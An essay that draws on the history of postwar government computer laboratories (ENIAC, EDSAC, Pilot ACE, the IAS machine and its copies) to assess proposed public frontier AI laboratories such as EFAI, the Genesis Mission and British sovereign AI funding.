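# Lessons from postwar government computing laboratories for publicly run frontier AI projects

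## The first government computers and how to judge their success

Between 1945 and the late 1950s, governments built or paid for many of the world's first electronic computers. The builders worked in standards institutes, universities and a few new companies, mostly in the United States and Britain, with smaller efforts in the Soviet Union, Sweden and Australia. Some had a machine running within two years and helped to start an industry. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) took about two years to move from a finished design to serious construction.

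Governments are now considering publicly run laboratories for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The founders of these laboratories face the same decisions about sponsorship, staffing, buying and secrecy. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) uses one part of this history, early weather forecasting by computer, as a case study for national AI strategies.

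### What a stored-program computer was

A stored-program computer holds its instructions in the same memory as its data. Its processor fetches and carries out one instruction after another, for example adding two numbers from memory and storing the sum. To change the task, the operator loads a different list of instructions. The first large electronic machines did not store their programs. Copeland and Proudfoot explain in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* that people had to re-route cables and set switches by hand for each new task on Britain's Colossus and the American ENIAC. Setting up and checking a new problem on ENIAC could take weeks, according to U.S. Army Ordnance's *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961).

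Most builders took the stored-program idea, directly or indirectly, from a 1945 paper called "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", which described a planned successor to ENIAC and circulated under the name of the mathematician John von Neumann. Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, note that the word "program" never appears in it. They trace the phrase "stored program" to a small IBM team in 1949, while other engineers of the time spoke of "EDVAC-type" machines. They also treat the shared memory as one part of a wider simplification, in which a single central adder replaced many duplicate circuits and the machine did one thing at a time. Which machine counts as the first stored-program computer therefore depends on how many of these features the definition requires.

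### Why valves and memory were the hard parts

Early computers switched their signals with valves (vacuum tubes), which worked far faster than mechanical relays but ran hot and burned out. ENIAC had nearly 18,000 of them and drew 174 kilowatts. U.S. Army Ordnance blamed valve failures for ninety per cent of ENIAC's stoppages. The engineers never solved the heat problem, which shortened the valves' lives further.

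Memory accounted for most of ENIAC's valves. Haigh and colleagues calculate that the machine used about 11,000 of them for a fast memory of just 200 decimal digits, or 55 valves a digit. It was impractical to store a program that way, let alone the data for a large problem. Memory that needed fewer valves made smaller machines possible. EDSAC, at Cambridge University, had around 3,000 valves, and NPL's Pilot ACE had 800.

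In 1946 the mercury delay line, which engineers had developed for wartime radar, looked like the memory device most likely to be ready first. A crystal at one end of a mercury-filled tube turned electrical pulses into sound. The sound took about a thousandth of a second to cross the mercury, and circuits at the far end turned it back into pulses, cleaned them up and sent them round again. Each EDSAC tube was about five feet long and stored 576 binary digits, according to *Early British Computers* (Lavington, 1980). Thirty-two of them gave the machine a main memory of 18,432 digits, or roughly 2,300 bytes. The drawback was that the machine had to wait for a digit to reach the end of the tube before reading it. On the Pilot ACE an addition took from 64 to 1,024 microseconds, depending on where the instruction sat in memory.

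Storage tubes avoided the wait by letting the machine go straight to any word. F. C. Williams and Tom Kilburn, working first at Britain's radar research establishment and then at Manchester University, stored digits as tiny spots of charge on the screen of an ordinary cathode ray tube. The charge leaked away in about a fifth of a second, so circuits had to renew it continually. By autumn 1947, Williams and Kilburn could hold 2,048 digits on one tube for hours, according to a history by the University of Manchester (1999). The American company RCA attempted a more ambitious tube, the Selectron, but took until 1951 to produce it in quantity. Von Neumann's group at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton had planned its computer around the Selectron but eventually switched to Williams's tubes.

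Haigh and colleagues think that whether a team got its machine running depended largely on whether it could make these memory devices work. Comparing laboratories by their finishing dates can therefore mislead, because a well-organised team that chose the wrong type of memory could easily finish later than a less organised team that chose the right one.

### Why states wanted them

The need for faster calculation arose first in gunnery. Every combination of weapon and ammunition needs its own firing table. After the United States entered the war, the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland fell behind on these tables, even with extra staff and, soon, two mechanical analysers running day and night. But according to *Military Roots* (Flamm, 1988), codebreaking was the first use to justify heavy spending on electronic machines. Britain's codebreaking machine Colossus went into operation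 in 1943. The US Navy built hundreds of special-purpose codebreaking machines, and in 1947 it ordered a general-purpose computer, hoping that one programmable machine could do many of their jobs.

Weapons designers soon followed. The nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos had a backlog of large calculations and used ENIAC to simulate chain reactions, as Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014) describe in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*. In Manchester, a government scientist working on atomic weapons had to lock himself into the university's computer room and destroy the printer's inking ribbon when he left.

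Civilian agencies had their own reasons for wanting computers. The US Census Bureau wanted to try electronic tabulation on the 1950 count, and its interest drew the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) into computing in 1946, according to NBS's own history (1955). Meteorologists wanted to forecast by solving the equations of the atmosphere. Yang describes the first demonstration, published in 1950, for which a team worked on ENIAC for 33 days and nights. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, too long to help anyone plan the next day, but the demonstration persuaded the American weather services to look into the method seriously.

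### Three ways of organising the work

It is easy to lump all these machines together as government computers, but the governments concerned stood in quite different relations to the engineers.

A state-run laboratory belongs to government and employs public servants. NPL was one, and so were the NBS laboratories in Washington and Los Angeles.

A state-funded laboratory is part of a university or non-profit institute, which hires its own staff and gets most of its money for computers from government. Under this arrangement, the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built Whirlwind, and the IAS built von Neumann's machine.

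Companies built computers under government contract and hoped to sell to other customers later. Engineering Research Associates, founded by veterans of the Navy's codebreaking unit, built the Navy's general-purpose machine, Atlas. ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, left the university in 1946 to set up a firm, which built the UNIVAC for the Census Bureau. In Britain, Ferranti won a five-year contract in 1948, worth an estimated £35,000 a year, to turn Manchester's machine into a product.

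A few cases are hard to classify. EDSAC ran on ordinary university research money plus £2,500 from J. Lyons, a catering company, so the state's part was indirect at most. Manchester's first machine cost little because the radar establishment supplied war-surplus valves and, in effect, sponsored the work. NBS ran its own laboratory and also supervised the purchase of computers from industry for other agencies.

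| Machine | Country | Arrangement | Work begun | First working program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | United States | State-funded (University of Pennsylvania) | 1943 | 1945 |
| Manchester Mark 1 | Britain | State-funded (Manchester University) | 1946 | 1948, as a small prototype |
| EDSAC | Britain | University, with little direct state money (Cambridge) | 1946 | 1949 |
| CSIRAC | Australia | State-run (Radiophysics Laboratory, Sydney) | about 1947 | 1949 |
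| Pilot ACE | Britain | State-run (NPL) | 1946 | 1950 |
| SEAC | United States | State-run (NBS, Washington) | 1948 | 1950 |
| SWAC | United States | State-run (NBS, Los Angeles) | 1948 | 1950 |
| Atlas | United States | Company under contract (Engineering Research Associates) | 1947 | 1950 |
| Whirlwind | United States | State-funded (MIT) | 1944, as a flight simulator | 1950 in part, 1951 in full |
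| MESM | Soviet Union | State-run (Academy of Sciences, Kiev) | about 1948 | about 1950 |
| BESM | Soviet Union | State-run (Academy of Sciences, Moscow) | about 1950 | about 1952 |
| IAS machine | United States | State-funded (Institute for Advanced Study) | 1945 | 1951 or 1952 |
| BESK | Sweden | State-run (Swedish Board of Computer Machinery) | after 1948 | 1953 |

The years given for the two Soviet machines and for the start of CSIRAC are the conventional ones and may be only approximate. For the other machines, the date depends on what counts as "working". Manchester's prototype ran its first program on 21 June 1948 with a memory of 32 words. Other departments could use the enlarged machine from April 1949, but it did not have paper-tape input and output until around October. The Pilot ACE ran a program on 10 May 1950. Lavington dates its full-time service from February 1952, while Archives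 of IT's *75 years since* has it in service in 1951. Flamm gives 1951 as the year the IAS machine was completed, but NIST's *Computer Development at the National Bureau of Standards* says productive operation began only in 1952. SEAC has three possible dates in the same spring, from first operation in April to a dedication ceremony in June.

The programs ENIAC ran in 1945 were wired by hand. In the spring of 1948 a team rewired it to read coded instructions from banks of switches, and it ran a complex program this way before the Manchester prototype ran any program. Haigh and colleagues do not call it the first stored-program computer without qualification, because its programs could not alter the switches. By 1948 ENIAC was at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, so if it counts, the first stored-program computer ran at a state-run laboratory and not at Manchester, as most accounts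 hold.

### Three measures of success

Speed is the time from approval to the first working program. Approval is when a sponsor commits money or an institution takes up a design, and the first program counts even if it is only a test. This measure makes projects with long preparation before approval look faster. SEAC took less than two years, but its engineers had already spent two years developing components.

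Service means doing useful work for people who have their own problems to solve. EDSAC is a clear example, since it provided a regular computing service to Cambridge researchers from early 1950 until July 1958. A machine that only its designers can keep running scores badly on service, however advanced it is.

Influence means the designs and people that a project passes on to others. It probably matters most over the long run and is the hardest to establish, because the sources disagree about who learned what from whom. Flamm lists CSIRAC among the unofficial copies of the IAS machine. The University of Manchester traces it to an engineer, Trevor Pearcey, who saw an electromechanical calculator at Harvard in 1945 and thought he could do better with electronics. The university's account is more convincing because CSIRAC used delay lines and was running test programs in late 1949, well before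 the IAS machine was finished.

ENIAC scores quite differently on the three criteria. Mauchly first proposed it in August 1942, and both the university and the Army ignored him. When he tried again the following spring, the Army took it up despite fierce opposition from the scientists who ran wartime research, who doubted that electronic equipment was reliable enough. The contract of 5 June 1943 committed $61,700 for six months' work. Nine supplements raised the total to $486,804, and Flamm puts the full cost of the system at almost $800,000. Partway through, the designers could have adopted a better form of memory, mercury delay lines. Paul Gillon, the officer responsible, insisted on the tested circuits they already had and obtained a separate contract for a new machine, EDVAC, that would use the delay lines. ENIAC was ready for testing in November 1945, 29 months after the contract. That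 was quick for the largest assembly of electronics then in existence, but too late to calculate firing tables for the war, which was the purpose that had justified building it.

ENIAC's service record is much better. By the Army's account, it was the main machine for American scientific computing through 1952. It ran until 2 October 1955. A U.S. Army Ordnance history credits it with 80,223 hours of successful operation. That is nearly every hour the machine stood assembled, so the figure must count time switched on, not time spent on problems. The same history reports about 100 hours of trouble-free running a week in the later years, still a heavy load for a machine from 1945.

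Almost no later computers followed ENIAC's design. When the university held a summer course on computer building in 1946, the organisers were so sure ENIAC's approach was obsolete that they had not planned to let the students use it, even though it was in the same building. Later machines drew instead on the EDVAC design and on people who had worked on ENIAC or attended the course. Maurice Wilkes attended the course and went home to Cambridge to build EDSAC. Harry Huskey, who had worked on ENIAC, spent 1947 at NPL and then designed SWAC in Los Angeles, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Harry D. Huskey papers*. Eckert and Mauchly's firm produced the UNIVAC, and customers eventually took 46 of them.

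How successful a project looks also depends on when it is assessed. In January 1947, ENIAC was in pieces, on its way to Maryland, and many of the engineers had left the university, so the project would have looked unsuccessful. EDVAC would have looked worse, and for longer. Flamm says its prototype ran only intermittently and the project was never fully completed, yet builders on both sides of the Atlantic had been working from its design since 1946.

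## What public and international AI laboratories are being proposed

By early December 2026, governments and think tanks had put forward many plans for public AI. Few of them describe a public frontier AI laboratory, meaning an organisation that one or more states control or mainly fund and that develops frontier AI or does research towards it. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory that seven European states launched on 2 December 2026. In the United States, the Genesis Mission links existing national laboratories into a platform for doing science with AI. Britain is spending public money on computers and on stakes in companies. Some writers and officials want a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at every mental task, but no government has publicly set one up.

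| | EFAI | Genesis Mission | British sovereign AI | A single AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Research on new kinds of AI | Faster science and engineering | A British stake in frontier AI | AGI, for one state or for all |
| Money | Over €1 billion, about €800 million of it private | Whatever Congress grants the Energy Department | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, with computers extra | No agreed budget |
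| Compute | 100 million GPU-hours a year | Supercomputers of 17 national laboratories | Public machines, growing twentyfold by 2030 | Unspecified |
| Legal form | Public-private non-profit | Federal programme in government-owned laboratories | Unit inside a ministry, with computers at universities | Contracts with companies, or a treaty body |
| Timetable | Operations from spring 2027 | First demonstration due in August 2026 | Computers by 2030 | None |

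### EFAI and the idea of a CERN for AI

EFAI's founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the European Commission. The French presidency's launch communiqué, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a laboratory that pools public computing capacity and private investment. The figures come from press reports. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives initial funding of over €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years and that the laboratory will be a non-profit. Paperjam's *IA* notes that the states have not yet settled what each will contribute.

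EFAI's funding would be unusual for a public laboratory. Government supplied most of the money for computers in the state-funded laboratories of the 1940s, but private investors would supply most of EFAI's cash, and the states would mainly contribute time on their supercomputers. Whether states "mainly fund" it therefore depends on what that computer time is worth. Five years at 100 million GPU-hours a year comes to 500 million hours, so the public share would exceed the private €800 million only if an hour is worth more than €1.60. Some recent commercial prices are above that and others below, so either share could be larger. The founders could still give the states control through a majority on the board, regardless of who contributes more.

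Reports also differ on the laboratory's purpose. Telecompaper describes it as working on frontier AI models. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) describes research on untried designs, such as models of the physical world that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes the seven states' venture as a collaboration to foster new start-ups. A laboratory could do some of each, but these goals require different staff and very different amounts of compute.

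EFAI appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported from an internal document that the initiative would launch in late March 2026. It too was to be a non-profit, and its early research priorities included world models, AI agents and physical AI, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. If this is the same project, it gained five member states and launched about eight months late. It would then open roughly a year and a half after the first announcement, which is respectable compared with the early computer projects. But ENIAC's time is counted from when its sponsor committed money, and by that measure the public half of EFAI has hardly started.

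Journalists and politicians often call plans like this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 25 member states share, but they have used the phrase for quite different things. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used it for a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris Action Summit*). Outside scientists and companies would use these centres, which would have no research programme of their own. The Commission has also set up RAISE, a "virtual institute" for AI in science. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes it as a distributed network of researchers with €107 million in funding.

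The most complete plan for a single institution is *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. CFG wants to give leading researchers ample resources and freedom, and to have them work on building AI that people can trust. It asked for €30–35 billion over the first three years.

### How large EFAI would be

The figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year is the least secure of the numbers, because it comes from Le Fil IA, a French news site whose software writes its summaries and publishes them before any human has read them. Taking it as correct, the conversion into machines is simple. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours:

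100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

That is the number of chips needed if they run continuously. In practice, machines stop for repairs and stand idle between jobs, so at 80 per cent use EFAI would need about 14,300.

Europe's public computers could supply this. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that opened at Jülich in 2025, has about 24,000 AI chips, so a little under six months of its time would meet EFAI's computing needs for a year. It is unclear whether Germany would give up half a year on its best machine, which other scientists are already using.

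Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU-hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2.8 million for its V3 model later that year. On chips of the same generation, EFAI could repeat Meta's training run three times a year, or DeepSeek's about 35 times, if it did nothing else. Both figures leave out most of the failed attempts and smaller experiments that come before a final run, and both models are now far behind the frontier. EFAI would therefore have ample computing power to try new designs at modest scale, but far too little to keep up with the largest companies by using their methods.

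EFAI's €1 billion is about a thirtieth of what CFG asked for. If EFAI spreads it over five years, as the private partners plan to do with their share, it will have €200 million a year, compared with the €10 billion or more a year that CFG asked for. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Fortune report that October. That is some $600 million a day, so Amazon would spend the equivalent of EFAI's entire budget in about two days. The comparison is a little unfair because Amazon's total includes warehouses, as well as data centres that it rents out to customers, and excludes researchers' pay. But even if only a hundredth of it went on research computers, Amazon would still spend about ten times as much in a year as EFAI.

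A fixed budget also buys less of a frontier model each year. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary on the earlier Franco-German plan, puts the growth in development costs at 3.5 times a year. At that rate the cost rises about 150-fold in four years, so a sum that paid for a whole frontier model in 2027 would pay for less than one per cent of one in 2031. CFG itself concludes instead that Europe has to act before entry becomes prohibitively expensive. It also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. EFAI's billion-euro budget has to cover five years and all its other expenses as well as training.

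CFG nonetheless welcomed the earlier plan's promise of the best-funded non-profit of its kind, and thought the funding would be enough to innovate and to scale up what worked. That is hard to reconcile with the €30 billion or more that CFG had asked for in *Building CERN for AI*. A non-profit could be the best-funded of its kind and still have less money than the organisations at the frontier, which are mostly companies.

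### The Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories in a platform, use them to train AI models for particular sciences, and have AI agents propose hypotheses and test them, partly in robotic laboratories. It hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The order gave the department 270 days, until late August 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. The order provided no money, since only Congress can appropriate it.

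Compute is less of a constraint here than in Europe. A month before the order, the department announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine of 100,000 AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. That is almost nine times EFAI's reported allowance.

The national laboratories only partly match the arrangements of the 1940s. The government owns them, as Britain owned NPL, but universities and companies operate all but one of them under contract and employ the scientists. The Genesis Mission is working with private AI developers rather than trying to replace them. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including three leading developers of frontier AI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The mission plans to build its own specialised models for fields such as fusion and materials. It is therefore a limited precedent for a public frontier laboratory,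 but it does show a government starting a large programme quickly by using sites, staff and machines it already had.

### Britain's funds and computers

British policy began with the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025. Clifford recommended a twentyfold increase in public research compute by 2030 and a new unit to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. The government accepted both recommendations. The Sovereign AI Unit, inside the science ministry, has up to £500 million.

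The largest public machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 AI chips. Running nonstop, it can deliver at most 48 million GPU-hours a year, nearly half of EFAI's reported allowance. But many research groups share those hours, and none could use the whole machine for months to train one large model.

The unit also pays for open scientific resources. One of its first grants, of up to £8 million, went to OpenBind, a consortium that plans to measure how drug-like molecules attach to proteins and publish the data for anyone training a model. Such funding is cheap, and useful even if Britain never has its own frontier developer. The overall approach resembles the government's 1948 contract with Ferranti more than NPL, because the state provides money and early orders while others build the product. Britain's return depends on the companies staying British, which a minority shareholding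 does not guarantee.

### One project for very powerful AI

Proposals for a single AGI project come in two versions with nearly opposite purposes. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended the national version in November 2024. It proposed a programme to reach AGI before China, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The commission wanted Congress to authorise long contracts with AI companies, cloud providers and data centre operators, and to give the work the highest priority for supplies. Despite the Manhattan Project comparison, it did not ask for a state-run laboratory, and it did not specify an amount of funding or a date.

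Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, who fear the technology itself, propose an international version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only body in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it jointly, impose a moratorium on advanced AI development by everyone else, and share the benefits. The consortium would have tight security and put safety before speed.

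The commission's plan and MAGIC have little in common beyond having one centre. Under the commission's plan, other countries stay free to compete, and a national project gives them a strong reason to. MAGIC is meant to stop that competition, so the laboratory is almost secondary to the treaty that gives it a monopoly. The American project could begin with an act of Congress and existing companies, while MAGIC could not begin without the agreement of the United States and China. EFAI needed only seven willing governments, because it does not require anyone else to stop competing.

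### The reasons for a public laboratory

European leaders talk most about independence. In September 2026 a group of economists, politicians and AI experts warned that the European Union risked becoming irrevocably dependent on "a handful of foreign governments and individuals", as trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reported. At the Paris meeting where the seven states launched EFAI, von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. French President Emmanuel Macron told the same meeting that Europeans had "no other choice" but to go faster. The press also presented EFAI in these terms, for example in Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026), which introduced it to Polish readers as a way to stop relying on American and Chinese technology. CFG is more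 specific about the dangers of dependence, listing data theft, restrictions on service and poor terms of trade.

By then, restriction of service had become a practical concern. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it introduced successors to both in November. Von der Leyen named no particular case in her reported remarks, but this one supports her argument. A customer who uses a model over the internet can lose access if the supplier's government restricts it, even if the customer has a good relationship with the supplier.

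A European laboratory would protect against the withdrawal of a hosted model because it would hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has the weights can run the model without asking anyone. But it would still need chips, and Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that even the Commission's planned €30 billion of computing centres would depend on American ones. Dependence on chips is less dangerous than dependence on a hosted model. A government can cut off access to a hosted model in a day, while chips already installed in Jülich or Bologna would keep working after an export ban, giving their owner several years to find replacements. The argument for a laboratory is weaker because a state that only wanted insurance against withdrawal could download a model with openly published weights and run it on its own machines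 for far less than €1 billion. The case for a laboratory therefore has to rest on wanting something better than the best open model, or on fearing that companies will stop publishing open models.

CFG's main reason for proposing a public laboratory is safety research. Companies must release products to earn money and stay ahead of their rivals, a pressure that CFG calls "release or perish". A non-profit without that pressure could spend years making models robust and interpretable (so that people can see why a model produces a given answer), even if this brought in no revenue. It could also try new approaches that investors would consider too risky. This is a good argument if politicians leave the laboratory alone, but a sponsor that expects victory can press for early results just as hard as shareholders do. Macron said at the Paris meeting that Europe wanted to win the race, and CFG itself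 urges speed so as not to miss the opportunity.

It is unclear how widely the benefits would be shared. Von der Leyen said in 2025 that shared computing centres would serve all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest". Le Fil IA describes EFAI as an open laboratory, which in principle lets anyone build on its results. Yet the earlier Franco-German plan was to hand successful projects to private investors once they could take them on, and EFAI's private partners presumably want something in return for their €800 million. If they get early access or the first option on spin-off companies, the benefits will be less widely shared than "open" implies.

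Americans have made the democratic argument more fully than Europeans. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University argued in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that a government should be able to build AI itself rather than have to rely on a few powerful companies whose interests may differ from the public's. Officials who answer to elected politicians would then decide what the most important systems are for. The argument is strongest for defence and public services, where the state is the user, and weaker for a laboratory like EFAI, at least until the founders settle who appoints its board.

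### The case against

Bertin Martens of Bruegel, an economic policy institute in Brussels, asked in a 2024 paper whether the EU should try to catch up with the United States or "prosper below the tech frontier". He argued that public subsidy cannot keep pace with the exponential growth in training costs, and that Europe would gain more productivity from applying AI well than from building the largest models. The figures for EFAI support his claim about subsidy, but his claim about productivity is harder to accept after the June withdrawal, because applying other people's models depends on those models staying available.

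The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has focused its criticism on plans for global control. In a 2023 study for the institute on existential risk and global governance, Adam Thierer doubted that rival powers would give up their own AI development to a common body. He also warned that enforcing a worldwide prohibition would itself create serious dangers, since somebody would need the power to watch and stop everyone else. These are serious objections to MAGIC, but they hardly apply to EFAI or the British programme, which would not restrict competitors.

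EFAI's supporters can reasonably reply to Martens that a laboratory looking for a new kind of AI does not need to match anyone's spending. If today's methods are close to a dead end, or if a much cheaper one exists, a few hundred good researchers with 11,400 chips might find an alternative. But if they published it, as an open laboratory should, the companies with the most chips would be best placed to use it, and most of those are American. Something similar happened with EDVAC, whose design Cambridge turned into a working machine before the University of Pennsylvania had its own running. EDVAC was very influential, but a government that had paid for it in order to be independent would have been disappointed.

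## Choosing between one national project and several

A government that wants a public frontier laboratory has to decide whether to fund one project or several. The argument for one is usually that experts are scarce, machines are expensive, separate teams waste both by duplicating work, and a single organisation is easier to oversee. The head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory wanted a single national computer in 1946, and France ended up relying on one. The American and Soviet governments paid for several machines at once.

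### Britain's national computer

Sir Charles Darwin, the director of NPL and a grandson of the naturalist, hoped that one computer at Teddington would serve the whole of Britain. In February 1946 Alan Turing gave NPL's executive committee a design for it, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), with an estimated cost of £11,200. NPL could not build a machine of that size itself, so Darwin looked for other organisations to build it under contract.

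Darwin first sought help with ACE from the Post Office, whose engineer Tommy Flowers had built Colossus. But rebuilding the telephone network after the war occupied nearly all of Flowers's staff, and they made little more than a few delay lines. Darwin then turned to the radar research establishment. *Early British Computers* quotes a report of a meeting on 22 November 1946, at which Darwin stressed the extreme importance of ACE and his visitors explained why they could hardly help. Most of their able circuit engineers had moved to atomic energy. F. C. Williams was leaving for Manchester in six weeks. Another group understood computing but not valve circuits, and was busy with military work.

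Experts were scarce, but their scarcity contributed to the single project's failure. Darwin had no power to move engineers to Teddington, and other parts of the same government had already claimed many of them. Those who were free to choose preferred to run their own projects. When NPL sent Williams a draft contract in December 1946, he turned it down. He did not need the money, the terms looked restrictive by academic standards, and neither Turing's design nor his personality suited the way Williams worked. Maurice Wilkes had offered to coordinate Cambridge's research with NPL's, but by April 1947 the two sides had dropped the idea of a contract for much the same reasons.

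Manchester's prototype ran in June 1948 and Cambridge's EDSAC in May 1949. Internal troubles slowed NPL, whose Pilot ACE first ran a year after EDSAC. *Early British Computers* suggests that with different personalities and resources, NPL or the Post Office could have finished a national computer by 1948. That may be true, but it would only have matched Manchester's timing, and the project would have needed engineers whom the Post Office could not spare.

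Staffing was a bigger obstacle than money. Max Newman, a Manchester mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, had a Royal Society grant of £30,000 for a computer. That was nearly three times Turing's estimate for the national machine, although his estimate was probably much too low.

The teams also wasted less effort than the third premise implies, because they learned from one another. Tom Kilburn, Williams's colleague, attended lectures on ACE that Turing and his assistant gave in London in the winter of 1946–47. Copeland and Proudfoot show that Kilburn's first design on paper, from December 1947, closely followed Turing's. Kilburn later said that the lectures had taught him only what his computer should not look like. Even by his account, NPL's work was of some use to Manchester, because it showed him a design to avoid.

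### One design and its copies

American agencies intended to fund several computers of the same kind. The Army and Navy paid most of the cost of developing the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton and wanted it as a prototype that other laboratories could copy for military work. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force later helped pay to run it.

The Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) was an odd place to build a computer, since it had no laboratories, some of its professors objected, and the engineers started in a basement. According to the institute's *Electronic Computer Project*, the machine took nearly six years, almost twice as long as expected, mainly because memory was harder to build than foreseen. The IAS formally dedicated it on 10 June 1952, but the chief engineer, Julian Bigelow, recalled that a Los Alamos team ran a thermonuclear calculation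 on it day and night for about 60 days in the summer of 1951. The Computer History Wiki's *IAS computer* dates its first operation to autumn 1950. The usual date of 1952 therefore overstates how long the machine took to become useful by at least a year.

Deane (2003), in *The IAS Computer Family Scrapbook*, counts 17 hand-built copies.

| Country | Copies of the IAS machine, with builder and year of completion |
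|---|---|
| United States | ORDVAC (University of Illinois, for the Army, 1951), MANIAC (Los Alamos, 1952), ILLIAC (University of Illinois, 1952), AVIDAC (Argonne, 1953), ORACLE (Argonne, for Oak Ridge, 1953), JOHNNIAC (RAND, 1954), MISTIC (Michigan State University, 1957), CYCLONE (Iowa State University, 1959) |
| Sweden | BESK (Royal Institute of Technology, 1953), SMIL (Lund University, 1956), EDB-1 (Facit, 1957), SARA (Saab, 1957), TRASK (Datasystem, 1965) |
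| Israel | WEIZAC (Weizmann Institute, 1955) |
| Australia | SILLIAC (University of Sydney, 1956) |
| Denmark | DASK (Academy of Technical Sciences, 1957) |
| Japan | MUSASINO-1 (Nippon Telegraph and Telephone, 1957) |

Companies added 29 production models, 19 of them IBM 701s. The Computer History Museum's *Establishing a Pattern* also counts 17 similar machines, but says they all used valves, which is not true of TRASK. The Institute for Advanced Study lists only 12 copies, two of which, BESM in Moscow and PERM in Munich, Deane leaves out for technical reasons. For example, a BESM instruction contained three memory addresses, while one on the Princeton machine contained a single address. Swedish engineers have long believed that BESM borrowed from their BESK, so some influence is likely even if BESM was not a copy.

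Two copies of the Institute for Advanced Study's computer, ORDVAC and MANIAC, were finished before the original. The Institute says AVIDAC was too, but Deane dates AVIDAC to January 1953. Bigelow recalled the original doing heavy work in the summer of 1951. If he was right, it was in use before any of the copies was finished.

Copying was fairly cheap. ORDVAC, MANIAC and AVIDAC cost about $250,000 each, compared with about $487,000 under the Army's contract for ENIAC, and Illinois later told Michigan State that it could copy ILLIAC for $120,000. The builders also experimented with the design. RAND gave JOHNNIAC the Selectron memory that Princeton had abandoned, and the Japanese engineers replaced most of the valves with magnetic components. Eight of the 17 machines descended from the original through ILLIAC or BESK. The copies did calculations for firing tables, the first hydrogen bomb, reactor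 designs and the Saab Draken fighter, far more work than one machine in Princeton could have taken on.

Copies of a bad design share its faults, so they do little to protect a country against it. Projects that had made different choices gave the United States that protection. SEAC, which used mercury delay lines, was running in spring 1950, so American agencies did not have to wait for Princeton to solve its memory problem.

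A small calculation shows when this kind of insurance is worth buying. Suppose that a single project has an even chance of choosing a memory that works in time. If three projects choose independently and each has the same chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 0.875

Splitting one budget three ways would lower each project's chance of success. If a single project with the whole budget had a 50 per cent chance, three would still be more likely to produce at least one success as long as each kept a chance above about 21 per cent, because 1 − (1 − 0.21)³ is roughly 0.5. The benefit disappears if all three choose the same memory technology, or if a third of the budget is too little to build anything.

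### France and Couffignal's machine

France had no such safeguard. The Institut Blaise Pascal, founded in 1946 and part of the national research agency, CNRS, was the country's first laboratory for electronic computers, according to *The Institut Blaise-Pascal (1946-1969) from Couffignal's Machine to Artificial Intelligence* (Mounier-Kuhn, 1989). Louis Couffignal, who ran its digital work, had written a doctoral thesis on calculating machines and had wanted to build his own since before the war. In May 1947 the CNRS board considered a proposal to hire the company Logabax to design and build it.

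Couffignal visited the United States in 1946 and learned about ENIAC, but he did not adopt the stored program. Carpenter (2018), in *A Meeting that Missed its Mark*, describes Couffignal's design as a fast electronic calculator with a small memory for data only. Logabax went bankrupt in 1952, and the machine was never finished. The institute finally got a computer from the British firm Elliott Brothers in 1955. CNRS abolished Couffignal's post two years later.

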